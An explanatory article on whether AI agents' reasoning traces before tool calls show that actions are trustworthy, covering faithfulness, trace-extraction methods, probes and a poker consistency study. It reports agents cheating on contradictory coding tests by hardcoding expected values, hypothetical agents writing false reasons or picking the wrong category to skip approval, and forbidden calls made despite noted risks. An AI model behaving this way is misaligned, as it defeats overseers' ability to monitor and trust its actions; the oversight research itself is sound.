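# Can an AI agent's reasoning before a tool call show whether its action should be trusted?

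## What is an agent's reasoning before a tool call, and when would it be evidence?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model receives a description of its situation, generates an action, receives the result and continues until the task is over. The most important actions are usually tool calls, which are structured requests that software outside the model executes, such as a database query, a file edit or a payment. Before a tool call, many agents generate text that works through the situation and concludes with what to do. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. People who supervise agents read it, or have another model read it, hoping to learn whether the action is safe to execute. Whether they can learn this from the trace depends on how the trace relates to the action.

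### One turn of the loop

For example, an agent might handle refunds for an online shop. The software around the model, called the framework (or "harness" or "scaffold" in some papers), supplies the prompt, keeps the history and executes the tool calls. The agent has two tools: `look_up_order`, which returns an order's record, and `issue_refund`, which refunds a customer's card. The prompt contains the shop's rules, a description of each tool and its arguments, and the customer's message. The rules allow a refund for a duplicate charge once the agent has checked the order. The customer writes that the shop charged her twice for a kettle on order 1182. Real test environments are similar; in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, the retail agent must authenticate the customer and get an explicit yes before it cancels, returns or exchanges anything.

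The model first generates a short trace, to the effect that the order record will show whether there are two charges for one purchase, and then the call `look_up_order(order_id="1182")`. The call is text in a fixed format, and nothing has happened outside the model yet. The framework then parses the call, queries the database and adds the result to the history: charge C1 for $49.99 at 10:02, charge C2 for $49.99 at 10:03, one kettle shipped. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labour as follows: "The model decides; the harness acts." OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the same division, in which the application executes the call, then sends the tool definitions, the original prompt, the call and its output back to the model.

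On the next pass, the model generates a second trace. It writes that C1 and C2 are a minute apart and only one kettle shipped, so C2 is a duplicate, and that the rules allow a refund, so it should refund C2. It then generates the call `issue_refund(charge_id="C2", amount=49.99)`. The framework executes the call and returns a receipt, and the model writes to the customer.

The useful moment for a supervisor is after that second trace ends and before `issue_refund` runs, while the money has not yet moved. A reasoning signal is anything someone measures at that moment to judge the coming action, either from the trace or from the model's internal activity while it generated the trace.

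### From ReAct to reasoning models

The alternation of reasoning and acting goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes an agent by its context *c*, which is everything it has observed and done so far, and a policy that gives the probability of each next action given *c*. *ReAct* adds all of language to the set of possible actions, so at any step the model can produce a "thought" instead of acting on the outside world. A thought brings back no observation and is only added to the context on which the next action depends. The trace can therefore influence the tool call, but the design doesn't force it to, because the call could depend instead on the customer's message and the order record, which are also in the context.

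With one or two worked examples in the prompt, this method beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on a text-based household game and by 10 on a simulated web shop. Yao and colleagues also claimed that people could inspect the traces to understand the "decision basis" of the model's actions. Their closest evidence is a hand-labelled sample of question-answering runs. Among runs with a correct answer, 6% had a hallucinated trace or facts, against 14% when the model reasoned without tools. The labelling checked whether the traces were true, but not whether they produced the answers. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance gains to the similarity between the worked examples and the task rather than to the interleaving of thought and action.

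ReAct used a prompt to elicit thoughts, but developers now train models to reason before they respond, and the models produce a trace by default. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for Claude users, reasoning is on by default in Claude 5 and later models, and several of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, don't allow it to be turned off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a reasoning effort of "none", and OpenAI says its recent models reason between tool calls as well as before the answer. However, a Claude model may skip reasoning on a simple request, and if a developer forces a tool call, on models that allow it, the response begins with the call and has no trace.

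Outsiders do not get the original text either. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI hides the raw reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may drop the hedging and backtracking that a supervisor would want to see.

### Plausible, correct, consistent, faithful

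People who call a trace "good" may mean that it is plausible, correct, consistent, or faithful. A trace is plausible if it makes sense to a reader as a reason for the action. It is correct if its claims are true and its inferences valid. It is consistent if the agent then takes the action that the trace names as the next step (the stated decision). It is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the action. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, which is probably why they so easily use it as a substitute for the other three. A supervisor at the refund desk would find every trace in the table below plausible.

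| What fails | Trace before the call | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Only one kettle shipped, so C2 is a duplicate. Refund C2, $49.99. | The record shows two kettles. The model misread it, and the misreading led to the refund. |
| Consistency | C2 is a duplicate. Refund C2, $49.99. | C2 is a duplicate and this reasoning led to the refund, but the call contains the amount 499.90. |
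| Faithfulness | C2 is a duplicate. Refund C2, $49.99. | C2 is a duplicate and the call matches. But the customer had threatened a bad review, and the model would have refunded her with or without a duplicate. |

A supervisor can catch the wrong amount by comparing the trace with the call, and the misread record by comparing the trace with the database, but neither comparison reveals the bad review. Whether the trace is faithful here depends on what the model would have done if the record had been different. *SIFT* (2026) likewise defines a trace as faithful if the computation it describes causally produced the answer, and unfaithful if features the trace omits, or some other computation, determined the answer. Nobody can directly observe what caused the answer, so researchers approximate it, for instance by planting a decisive cue that the trace leaves out, or by having experts audit the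 case.

Failures of consistency are easier to document. *Mind the GAP* (2026) calls one kind a "risk-acknowledged departure", in which the trace explicitly mentions a risk and the model makes the forbidden tool call anyway.

Papers use these terms differently. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a reasoning step unfaithful when the agent's available evidence does not support it. Their example is an agent that names the right book series by relying on an assumption that presupposes the answer. In the terms above, that is a failure of correctness, and the reasoning may well have driven the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates validity from faithfulness, and asks researchers who use traces as evidence to test whether the traces represent the model's decision process instead of assuming that they do.

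### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

Some versions of faithfulness are harder to establish than others. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish two in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. They study driving models that take in camera images and generate a trace, then a planned path for the car. The trace contains a description of the scene, a justification, and a named manoeuvre such as keeping the lane.

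Behavioural faithfulness is the kind a judge can assess from recorded traces alone. The judge checks whether five pairs agree: scene and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. Each pair scores 1 or 0, and the overall score is their product, so one disagreement makes it zero. One model in the study wrote that it needed to slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up, so its reasoning did not match its path.

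Mechanistic faithfulness requires the trace to causally link the situation to the action. It is defined by an intervention in which someone overwrites part of the trace and lets the model continue. The action must then follow from the new text, and the original situation must not be able to bring back the old action by bypassing the trace. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in a self-driving car's trace, the car must turn right. If someone changes "refund C2" to "no duplicate, decline" in the refund agent's trace, the agent must not call `issue_refund`, even though the record with the two charges is still in its context.

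Foutter and colleagues prove that, given a perfect judge, every mechanistically faithful model passes the behavioural checks. An unfaithful model can pass too, because it can compute its action along a path that bypasses the trace and still generate text that fits. A failed check is therefore evidence that the trace is unfaithful, but a pass is only weak evidence that it is faithful. By this standard, the $499.90 refund breaches faithfulness as well as consistency. It breaches consistency alone only under a looser definition of faithfulness, which the trace meets because it explains why the customer got a refund.

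Their definition of mechanistic faithfulness is also very demanding, because it assumes that each part of the trace sums up everything relevant that came before it. An ordinary language model has its whole context available as it generates a tool call, so the order record can always influence the refund directly, without going through the trace. For such agents, mechanistic faithfulness can only be a matter of degree, and experiments should measure how much of the influence goes through the trace.

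A gain in performance doesn't answer that question either. When Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model only to reduce the error of its planned path, the average error on German roads fell by about a third. The share of outputs that passed all five checks rose from 27.7% to 43.4%, so more than half still failed at least one.

### Trustworthy actions

An action is trustworthy if the rules permit it, if what the agent has established supports it, and if it serves the user's purpose. Support is the easiest condition to overlook. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that should refund charge C2 but looks up only C1. The refund goes through, and the amounts happen to match and the rules happen to allow it, but the agent has established nothing about C2. The paper defines an action as supported only if the agent has established every fact the action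 requires, for the right entity, before acting.

In practice, a model can be much better at judging a proposed action than at acting itself. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two frameworks, on 656 cases. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own framework, gave the right verdict in 97.7% of the cases where it only had to allow, block or defer a proposed action. It met the standard in 60.3% of the cases where it had to gather the evidence itself and then take a single action. So a model may judge a proposed refund correctly and still issue one too early.

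Their scoring needs no reasoning trace, since software replays the tool calls and checks what the agent had looked up. The agent's purpose is harder to check that way. Bobadilla and colleagues describe a coding agent that comments out one line of a test file and then runs the tests. The command is the same whether the agent is exploring or switching off a test it cannot pass, so a trace could add information about its purpose.

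A faithful trace can precede a bad action. The refund agent might write that the customer is angry, that a refund will end the conversation and that it will skip the lookup, and then do so for that reason. Bobadilla and colleagues observed similar behaviour in a framework they built, which refuses to run a command unless the model declares a reason for it. They gave two models programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. The agent cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs, and in 44 of those 49 it disclosed the cheating in its declared reasons. In one case, it said it was hardcoding a table of the expected values. The experiment did not test whether these reasons caused the edits, but having to declare them did not stop the agent from cheating in these runs.

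The reverse happens too. *Project Ariadne* (2026), an audit of agents' reasoning, forced an agent to start from a premise that denied human-caused climate change. The agent's final answer was almost identical to its original one (0.97 on a similarity scale). The researchers took this as proof that the trace was an after-the-fact justification. That may be right, but the agent may instead have corrected the planted error in later steps of the trace, which would make the trace more faithful than it looks. Either way, the customer in the last row of the table got the refund she was owed.

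A supervisor can read a faithful trace as an account of what caused the action, but must still judge whether those causes are good ones. A signal's likelihood ratio is a more direct measure for deciding whether to let the action run. It is how many times more often the signal appears before untrustworthy actions than before trustworthy ones. A signal with a ratio of 1 carries no information about trustworthiness, and how useful a higher ratio is depends on how common untrustworthy actions are overall.

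The 44 disclosures in 49 cheating runs give only one of the two rates needed for such a ratio, because Bobadilla and colleagues did not report how often similar reasons appeared in honest runs. A signal should also provide information that the action itself does not. Li and colleagues had a monitor judge whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. The monitor was right on a small set of cases, but so was a rule that used only the final answer.

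### Signals inside the model

Reasoning signals can also come from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). At each layer, these numbers form a list, or vector, and some directions in the space of these vectors correspond to recognizable properties of the text or of the output that follows.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. To build one for the refund agent, a researcher would record the activations before several thousand tool calls, label each recording by whether the next call was `issue_refund`, and fit the classifier to the labels. If the activations are recorded before the trace begins, the probe can also test whether the choice of tool is already present in them. A probe cannot show whether the model uses the information it picks up. To test that, researchers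 use steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports a "tool-call vector" for the decision whether to call any tool, and finds that it works across tools, domains and phrasings of the request.

Li and colleagues show why both steps are necessary. They fed a model's analyses of possible security flaws back into it, recorded the activations, and trained probes to detect whether an analysis contained particular steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text did about as well. Because the analysis was part of the model's input, the probes may have detected only how the model encoded that text.

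The researchers then removed the direction that the vulnerability probe had found, a technique closely related to steering, and had the model answer again. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Removing a random direction changed the verdict in 5 to 11 cases, so only the excess over that range is evidence that the probe's direction in particular affected the verdict, and that excess was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051).

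## How can a signal be extracted from an agent's reasoning?

A supervisor at the refund desk rarely has the exact text of the model's reasoning. The model generates a trace, the provider returns some version of it, the framework logs part of that version, and a person or program turns the log into a label ("intends to refund C2") or a score (0.8) that can be used to judge a tool call. Information can be lost at every stage, so the choice of method depends first on how much of the reasoning is still available.

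### What providers return around a tool call

As of 25 November 2026, a response from Anthropic with a tool call can contain "thinking" blocks, but on current Claude models their text is empty unless the developer asks for a summary. Each block also carries the full reasoning in encrypted form. The developer must send the block back unchanged with the tool's result so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The refund agent's notes on C1 and C2 would therefore pass through the shop's servers in a form the shop can't read. Several current models may refuse if the developer asks them to write out their internal reasoning in the ordinary answer.

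Some Claude models can also write a progress update before a tool call, telling the person watching what the model has found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's example, the model has confirmed that some code never refreshes an expired token and is about to edit `auth.py`. These notes are convenient for a supervisor because they put a stated decision next to the call. But the model writes them for an audience, Anthropic returns only a summary of them, and the models write fewer of them in long chains of tool calls. If the developer asks for summaries of all the reasoning, the notes come back in the same kind of block as the rest of the reasoning and can't be told apart from it.

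The 4 June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.5. Developers can opt in to a summary, and OpenAI recommends that they send the reasoning items back with the tool's output. The response also includes the number of reasoning tokens, such as 1,024, but not their text. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November 2026, developers can't get token probabilities while reasoning is on. OpenAI's own systems monitor GPT-6 Astra asynchronously for misalignment, so an alert might arrive after the refund has gone out.

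Google also uses encrypted blocks, called signatures. According to Google's *Thought signatures* (as of 29 August 2026), they can accompany a function call, and with Gemini 3 models a request fails if the developer doesn't send them back. In another Google interface, the Interactions API, every reasoning step has a signature, but the step's summary may be empty, according to *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese-language Google guide (version of 25 May 2026).

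Open-weight models are different because whoever runs one has every token it generates, including its reasoning. Developers often run one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with a program called vLLM. An undated automated answer in the vLLM forum thread *can we preserve reasoning state across turns for multi-turn conversations for gpt-oss* advises them to start the server with a component that separates the reasoning from the answer, and to append the reasoning to the history themselves. The history still isn't complete, because the model's message format requires developers to drop the reasoning from earlier turns.

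### What the framework keeps

The framework can lose reasoning that the provider returned, or prevent the model from generating any. LiteLLM is a library that gives developers one interface to many providers' models. Its *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* describes an optional workaround for when a tool call in the history has lost its thinking blocks. For that turn, LiteLLM removes the setting that enables reasoning, so that the request doesn't fail. A model that reasons only when this setting is present would then make its next tool call without a reasoning trace. Anthropic's interface also silently disables reasoning for a request if a developer switches reasoning on or off between a tool call and its result.

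The reasoning a user sees on screen may also differ from what the model has in its context. According to a reply in the July 2026 forum thread *How should reasoning content and encrypted reasoning content be passed in BYOK*, the code editor Cursor can display live reasoning but doesn't reliably send it back to the model on later turns when users connect a model with their own access key. A user could therefore read a sensible plan that the model no longer has when it makes its next call.

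A missing trace is hard to interpret because the model may have skipped reasoning on a simple request, the provider may have withheld the text, or the framework may have discarded it. Anthropic's raw response contains no reasoning block if the model skipped reasoning, and a block with empty text if the reasoning was withheld, but a framework that logs only text loses this distinction. A useful log would record whether a block was present, which display setting applied, and whether the text is a raw trace, a summary or a progress update.

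### From a log to a label or score

The table compares six methods for the last stage.

| Method | Input | Output | Access needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | The trace | The action named in a matching phrase | Readable trace | It picks an action that the model considered and rejected |
| Decision tag | A fixed line that the prompt asks for | One action | Control of the prompt, readable line | The tag is missing or contradicts the text above it |
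| Reason field | A required argument of the tool call | A short text, sometimes with a category | Control of the tool definitions | The model writes a plausible reason to complete the form |
| Language model as judge | The trace, often with the call and the history | A label or score, often with an explanation | Readable trace | The judge resolves an ambiguous passage the wrong way |
| Token-probability confidence | The probabilities of the generated tokens | A number | Token probabilities | Confidence is high in a wrong or forbidden action |
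| Recorded activations | Activations at chosen tokens | A probe's score | The model's weights | The probe tracks the wording of the text instead of the decision |

To see how the text methods differ, suppose that the refund agent has looked up order 1182 once and then generates this trace:

> C1 and C2 are a minute apart and only one kettle has shipped, so I could refund C2 now. But a second kettle may still be waiting to ship. I should look up the order again before I issue a refund.

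In the trace, the agent mentions two actions and decides to look up the order. A program that searches for the word "refund" returns the wrong label, and so does one that takes the last action mentioned, because the trace ends with "issue a refund". A program that looks for the verb after "I should" gets this trace right, but it would fail on "I should be able to refund C2 once I have checked the order". Any fixed pattern misses some phrasings, so when a researcher counts how often agents depart from their stated decisions, some of the apparent departures may be errors in extracting the decision.

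A decision tag is a line such as `DECISION: look_up_order` that the prompt tells the model to write at the end of its trace. A program can read this line without interpreting any prose. However, if the model writes the line inside a hidden trace, the provider's summary may leave it out. The instruction also changes the model's input, and having to commit to one action may change which action the model takes. A clear tag can also follow unclear reasoning. If the model ended the trace above with `DECISION: issue_refund`, the program would return `issue_refund` and miss the contradiction.

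A language model acting as judge could probably read this trace correctly, because it can tell that "could" introduces an option and "should" introduces a decision. It is more likely to misread the trace if it also sees the call. If the next call is `issue_refund`, the judge may take "I could refund C2 now" as the decision and report that the trace and the action agree. It is safer to have the judge label the trace before it sees the call, and then compare the label with the call. Even then, two judges may disagree about the same trace.

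None of these methods can recover information lost at an earlier stage. For example, a provider's summary of this trace might mention only that the agent is considering a refund for a duplicate charge. The pattern and the judge would then both return `issue_refund`. When the agent looked up the order instead, a supervisor would see a mismatch, even though the call agreed with the original trace.

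### A reason inside the tool call

Tool arguments don't have this problem, because the framework needs their exact text to execute the call. A framework can use this by adding a required `reason` argument to every tool, as Bobadilla and colleagues' framework does. After the trace above, the call would be `look_up_order(order_id="1182", reason="Check whether a second kettle is still to ship before refunding C2")`.

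The case for the field is that ordinary logs record what an agent did but not what it was trying to do, and a hidden or summarised trace doesn't fill that gap. A required reason is recorded next to the action it explains, and the model writes it before the action takes effect rather than afterwards to satisfy an auditor.

The field becomes more useful if the agent must also choose a category from a short list, such as "collect information", "change something" or "undo a change". The framework can then check the command against the category without understanding the task. For example, it can refuse a command that deletes a file if the agent chose "collect information". A shop could also require a person to approve every call in the "change something" category. A free-text reason can also reveal a mistaken belief before the agent acts on it. If the agent gives "only one kettle was ordered"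 as its reason for a refund and the record lists two, a supervisor who reads the reason can stop the payment.

The main objection is that the model has to write something in the field whether or not it explains the action. An agent that refunds a customer because she threatened a bad review can write "duplicate charge", and the call will pass every check just described. A minimum length doesn't help much, because a long false reason is as easy to generate as a short one. Categories have the same weakness. If calls that change something wait for approval and calls that collect information don't, an agent can skip approval by choosing the wrong category. For a tool like `issue_refund`, which always moves money, the framework should set the category itself.

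The order of the arguments also matters. A language model generates a call from left to right, so if `reason` comes last, its text can't have influenced the charge and the amount, which the model has already written. Putting `reason` first makes that influence possible, but it may also change what the model does. In either order, the model writes the reason and the call in the same short stretch of text, so it is not surprising when they agree.

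The field has some value despite this objection. In Bobadilla and colleagues' coding experiment, the agents disclosed most of their cheating in their declared reasons. But a reason is only a claim about what the agent intends, so its value depends on having something independent to compare it with.

### Comparing the trace with the evidence

One independent source is the record of what the agent's tools have returned. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) introduces TRACE, a method that gives this record to a language-model judge as a structured "evidence bank". After each step *k*, TRACE adds an entry (*a*ₖ, *i*ₖ, *o*ₖ) containing the tool, the arguments and the result. The judge then checks whether the agent's next thought follows from the entries collected so far. If it doesn't, the step counts as a hallucination, and the run's score is the share of such steps.

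In the refund example, the bank contains one entry after the first lookup. The claim that only one kettle has shipped follows from that entry, but the claim that the rules allow a refund does not, because the rules come from the prompt, not from a tool. Under TRACE's definition, a thought that relies on the model's own correct knowledge is still a hallucination. A shop that used the method would have to add its rules and the customer's message to the bank.

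To test TRACE, the researchers planted faults, in the form of invented thoughts, in human-curated examples of agents using tools. They then measured how often the judge labelled a step correctly. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, adding the evidence bank raised accuracy from 89.0% to 96.0%. With Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 89.7% to 95.2%, but with o3-mini it stayed at 94.7%. These figures count every step, including those without a planted fault, so even a lenient judge would score high if faults were rare. Planted faults may also be easier to find than the ones agents make on their own.

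The method tests whether a trace is correct, not whether it is faithful, so it would not flag a trace for leaving out the customer's threat of a bad review.

### Confidence over the course of a run

Token probabilities can contain information that the text leaves out. In the example trace, the model might have given "look" a probability of 0.5 and "refund" 0.45 after "I should". The finished sentence would sound decided even though the model was almost as likely to write "refund".

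Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, sets out a plan to follow such confidence through a whole run. The method would divide the reasoning before each tool call into parts about planning, choosing a tool and constructing its arguments. It would compute a confidence for each part from the token probabilities and combine them into a raw score for the step. The score would then carry over from one step to the next:

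*c*ₜ = δ · *c*ₜʳᵃʷ + (1 − δ) · *c*ₜ₋₁ · γ

Here *c*ₜ is the confidence at step *t*, δ is a weight between 0 and 1, and γ is a discount for surprising tool results. To compute γ, the method uses the model's token probabilities to estimate the probability of each kind of result, such as success or an error. If exactly one kind then occurs, Mao's formula for γ reduces to that kind's estimated probability.

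Suppose δ is 0.4, and the previous confidence and the new raw score are both 0.9. If the model assigned a probability of 0.8 to a successful lookup and the lookup succeeds, the new confidence is 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.79. If the lookup instead returns an error to which the model assigned a probability of only 0.1, the new confidence is about 0.41. The error's low probability reduces the score even if the agent's next trace sounds as assured as before.

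Mao would then group tool calls into six to ten types and look for patterns that predict failure, such as a drop in confidence whenever the agent moves from gathering information to writing up a result. The aim is to give a warning before the agent does something irreversible.

Most of this is still only proposed. Mao's preliminary results on confidence estimation come from the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on reasoning benchmarks, not from agents that use tools. They do show that simple confidence measures are unreliable, since three simpler methods, including asking the model to rate itself, had average gaps of 14 to 19 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on a set of exam mathematics problems. The discount for surprising results, the types of action and the search for patterns have yet to be tested on tool-use benchmarks. Those tests would compare the confidence at each step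 with the success of the whole task, which is a rough standard because a single bad step can make a run fail. A model can also be highly confident about a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

The other limitation is that providers may withhold token probabilities. In that case, Mao's fallback is to sample the same step five to ten times and measure how often the answers agree. This multiplies the compute needed and, unlike token probabilities, doesn't show whether the model was uncertain about the plan, the tool or the arguments.

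Recorded activations require still more access and are available mainly to people who run the model themselves. They are captured at the first stage, so no summary or logging error can distort them. The probe still needs labelled examples, and if a researcher labels them by phrase matching, the probe may learn to repeat that method's mistakes.

### Reconstructing reasoning that nobody recorded

Sometimes an agent makes a tool call without leaving a reasoning trace. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem at a time when many agents ran on models that answered without writing out any reasoning. Asking such a model to write out its reasoning would change its input and perhaps its decision. Watson leaves the agent unchanged and uses a second copy of the model, the surrogate, to work out afterwards how the agent might have arrived at its output.

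The surrogate uses the same model and settings as the agent. It receives the agent's prompt and output and fills in the reasoning between them. If the model can't fill in text between a given beginning and end, the surrogate reasons from the prompt alone, and Watson discards every attempt whose output differs from the agent's.

Watson then tests whether the surviving explanations mention the parts of the prompt that influenced the output. It removes one part at a time, runs the agent again, and measures how much the probabilities of the output change. A judge receives the ten most and ten least influential parts and rejects explanations that emphasise the wrong ones. In the refund example, removing the customer's threat of a bad review might greatly change the probability of a refund. An explanation that mentions only the duplicate charge should then fail the test. Once at least ten explanations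 have passed, another model summarises what they have in common.

Rombaut and colleagues showed that the reconstructions can help with debugging. In two cases where a coding agent was looking for a bug in the wrong files, a developer read the reconstruction and wrote a hint, and the agent then found the right file. The reconstructions had less effect when a model wrote the hints. When the model was given both the agent's answer and the reconstruction, one coding agent found the right location in 75 of 103 tasks, compared with 71 when the model was given only the answer. Another agent found it in 34 of 57 tasks, compared with 33. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences on a multiple-choice test.

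In a September 2025 revision, they also compared reconstructions with original traces. They gave Qwen3-8B 374 questions, once with reasoning on and once with it off, and used Watson to explain the answers from the runs without reasoning. The two runs gave the same answer to 307 questions, and a judge found the reconstruction equivalent to the original trace for 212 of them. Rombaut and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction may sometimes be more accurate, because original traces can be unfaithful. That is possible, but the comparison can't show whether it's true, because nobody knew the true cause of any answer. The original trace also came from a different run than the one Watson was explaining.

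A reconstruction is weaker evidence than an original trace because the surrogate writes it after the tool call. The original trace was in the model's context when it generated the call, so it could have influenced the call. Watson also selects explanations that end in the action the agent took, so agreement between the two is guaranteed and isn't evidence that the explanation is accurate. If the agent decided to look up the order but issued a refund instead, an original trace would show the mismatch, while a reconstruction would give a plausible argument for the refund.

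The most informative part of Watson is probably the test that removes parts of the prompt, because it measures how they influence the agent's own output. But the test requires token probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't return for its models while they reason.

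## Does the agent do what its reasoning says?

A supervisor who has extracted the stated decision from a trace can compare it with the tool call that follows. This catches an agent that decides to look up an order but issues a refund instead. It misses an agent whose decision doesn't follow from its reasoning. For example, an agent might write that refunds require a duplicate charge, note that there is no duplicate, then decide to refund the customer anyway and issue the refund. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured each kind of mismatch separately by having language models play poker. The models almost always carried out their stated decisions, but those decisions often didn't follow from the reasoning above them.

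### Poker as a test of consistency

In poker, a simple rule can determine from two numbers which action an agent's reasoning calls for, which is hard to do exactly in most tasks. Wang built a Texas Hold'em simulator in which a language model plays every seat. On each turn, the model receives its cards, the shared cards, the pot size and the available actions, and responds with a fold, check, call or raise in a machine-readable format. Every player starts each hand with 10,000 chips, so earlier losses don't carry over. Wang ran 200 hands each with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. In every hand, four copies of the same model played against each other, each with a different prompt.

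The reference rule compares a hand's equity with the pot odds. Equity is roughly the probability that the hand will win, and the simulator estimates it by playing out the remaining cards 500 times. The pot odds are the cost of a call divided by the pot plus that cost. If the pot contains 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167, and calling is profitable in the long run if the hand wins more than one time in six. The rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and call in between. Wang uses the rule as a fixed point of comparison and doesn't claim that it is optimal play.

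One of the prompts told the model to think step by step and then write a line such as `DECISION: call` before acting. Wang extracted the model's stated decisions in two ways, by searching its prose for phrases such as "should raise" and by reading the `DECISION` line.

| Model | Mismatch with action, phrase matching | Share of responses parsed | Mismatch with action, decision tag | Share of responses parsed |
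|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not meaningful | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning in a separate field, so phrase matching found only three decisions in its answers. It also often ended its turn before writing the tag, and Wang excluded those responses.

Wang concludes that the large mismatch rates come from the parser, which often picks an action that the model only mentioned in passing. This is probably the main explanation, but part of the drop may be due to a different prompt. Haiku's tag figure has a confidence interval too narrow for the few hundred decisions made under the step-by-step prompt, so it seems to come from a larger run with a stricter answer format.

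A tag can also contradict the prose above it, and the tag method misses this if the action matches the tag. Some of the 22 to 26% could therefore be real contradictions. The low rates do show that these models rarely write one action in the tag and take another.

### Overriding a stated rule

Wang examined the step from reasoning to decision with a prompt that requires four labelled lines before the action: equity, pot odds, rule and decision. Haiku played 150 hands under this prompt and made 2,032 decisions, of which 1,928 had a fully readable response.

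In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It then wrote out the rule, which was to raise if equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. Its equity was almost twice the 0.217 threshold, but Haiku wrote `DECISION: call` and called, explaining that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents." A check that compares only the `DECISION` tag with the action would pass this hand.

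Haiku's action matched the reference rule in 62.1% of the readable decisions and differed in 731. Wang could classify 653 of these errors:

- In 37.8%, the inputs were wrong, meaning that the stated equity was more than 0.15 away from the simulator's estimate.
- In 33.4%, the inputs were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them, as in the hand above.
- In 28.8%, the hand was close to a threshold.

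DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule much less often than Haiku did, in 3.1% of all readable decisions compared with 11.3%. Of DeepSeek-Reasoner's 466 classifiable errors, 8.4% were misapplications, 51.5% involved wrong inputs, and 40.1% involved close hands.

Haiku erred toward caution in 217 of its 218 misapplications (99.5%), calling, checking or folding when the rule implied a raise. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions, so Haiku must be letting phrases such as "a weak hand" override a comparison it can make. But a raise is the boldest action available, so any mistake when the rule implies one is a cautious mistake. If the rule implied a raise in most hands, even random errors would be mostly cautious, and Wang doesn't report how often it did. The size of the margins is better evidence, because the stated equity exceeded the threshold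 by 0.19 on average, and a model that can play poker at all is unlikely to misjudge such a difference so often.

Wang also tested the explanation directly. In another 150 hands, two of the four seats were told to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the quality of the hand. Those seats misapplied the rule in 6.8% of decisions, compared with 13.9% for the other two, and their agreement with the reference rule was 68.8%, compared with 60.6%. Haiku could evidently apply the rule in many of the cases where it otherwise didn't. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still cautious.

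The prompt supplied the rule's exact wording and required the model to write it out, so the rule was hardly the agent's own, although Wang describes the call as a failure to follow the agent's own stated rule. The rule is also crude poker advice, because calling with a middling hand against several opponents can be sensible. Haiku may have been playing by its own judgement and copying the rule because the format required it. If so, the call is less of a mistake, but the trace is no better as evidence, because the rule line doesn't describe how Haiku decided. The remark about marginal strength may be a closer description.

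Similarly, if the framework required the refund agent to quote the shop's policy before each refund, the agent could quote it correctly every time and still decide on other grounds. A supervisor would have to check whether the policy, applied to the facts in the trace, leads to the decision.

### Kinds of mismatch between the trace and the call

If the call doesn't match the stated decision, it helps to know what went wrong. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a language-model judge four categories, which apply to the refund agent as follows.

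| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent writes that it will look up the order, then calls `issue_refund`. |
| Wrong parameters | The agent writes that it will refund $49.99, then calls `issue_refund` with 499.90. |
| Omission | The agent writes that it will look up the order again, but never does. |
| Undeclared action | The agent refunds C1 as well as C2, and nothing in the conversation accounts for it. |

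Under the judge's instructions, an announced lookup doesn't count as omitted if the agent makes the call after further reasoning or after another call it announced earlier. A call also counts as declared if its purpose goes back to an earlier turn of the conversation. A checker without these exceptions would raise many false alarms, because agents often announce a plan once and carry it out over several calls.

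Yang and colleagues compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for signs of distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Their "alignment" score measures how similarly two models move from reasoning to action. Two models that make the same kind of mistake can score high, so the score doesn't measure how often a model's actions match its reasoning. The researchers also don't report how often each kind of mismatch occurs.

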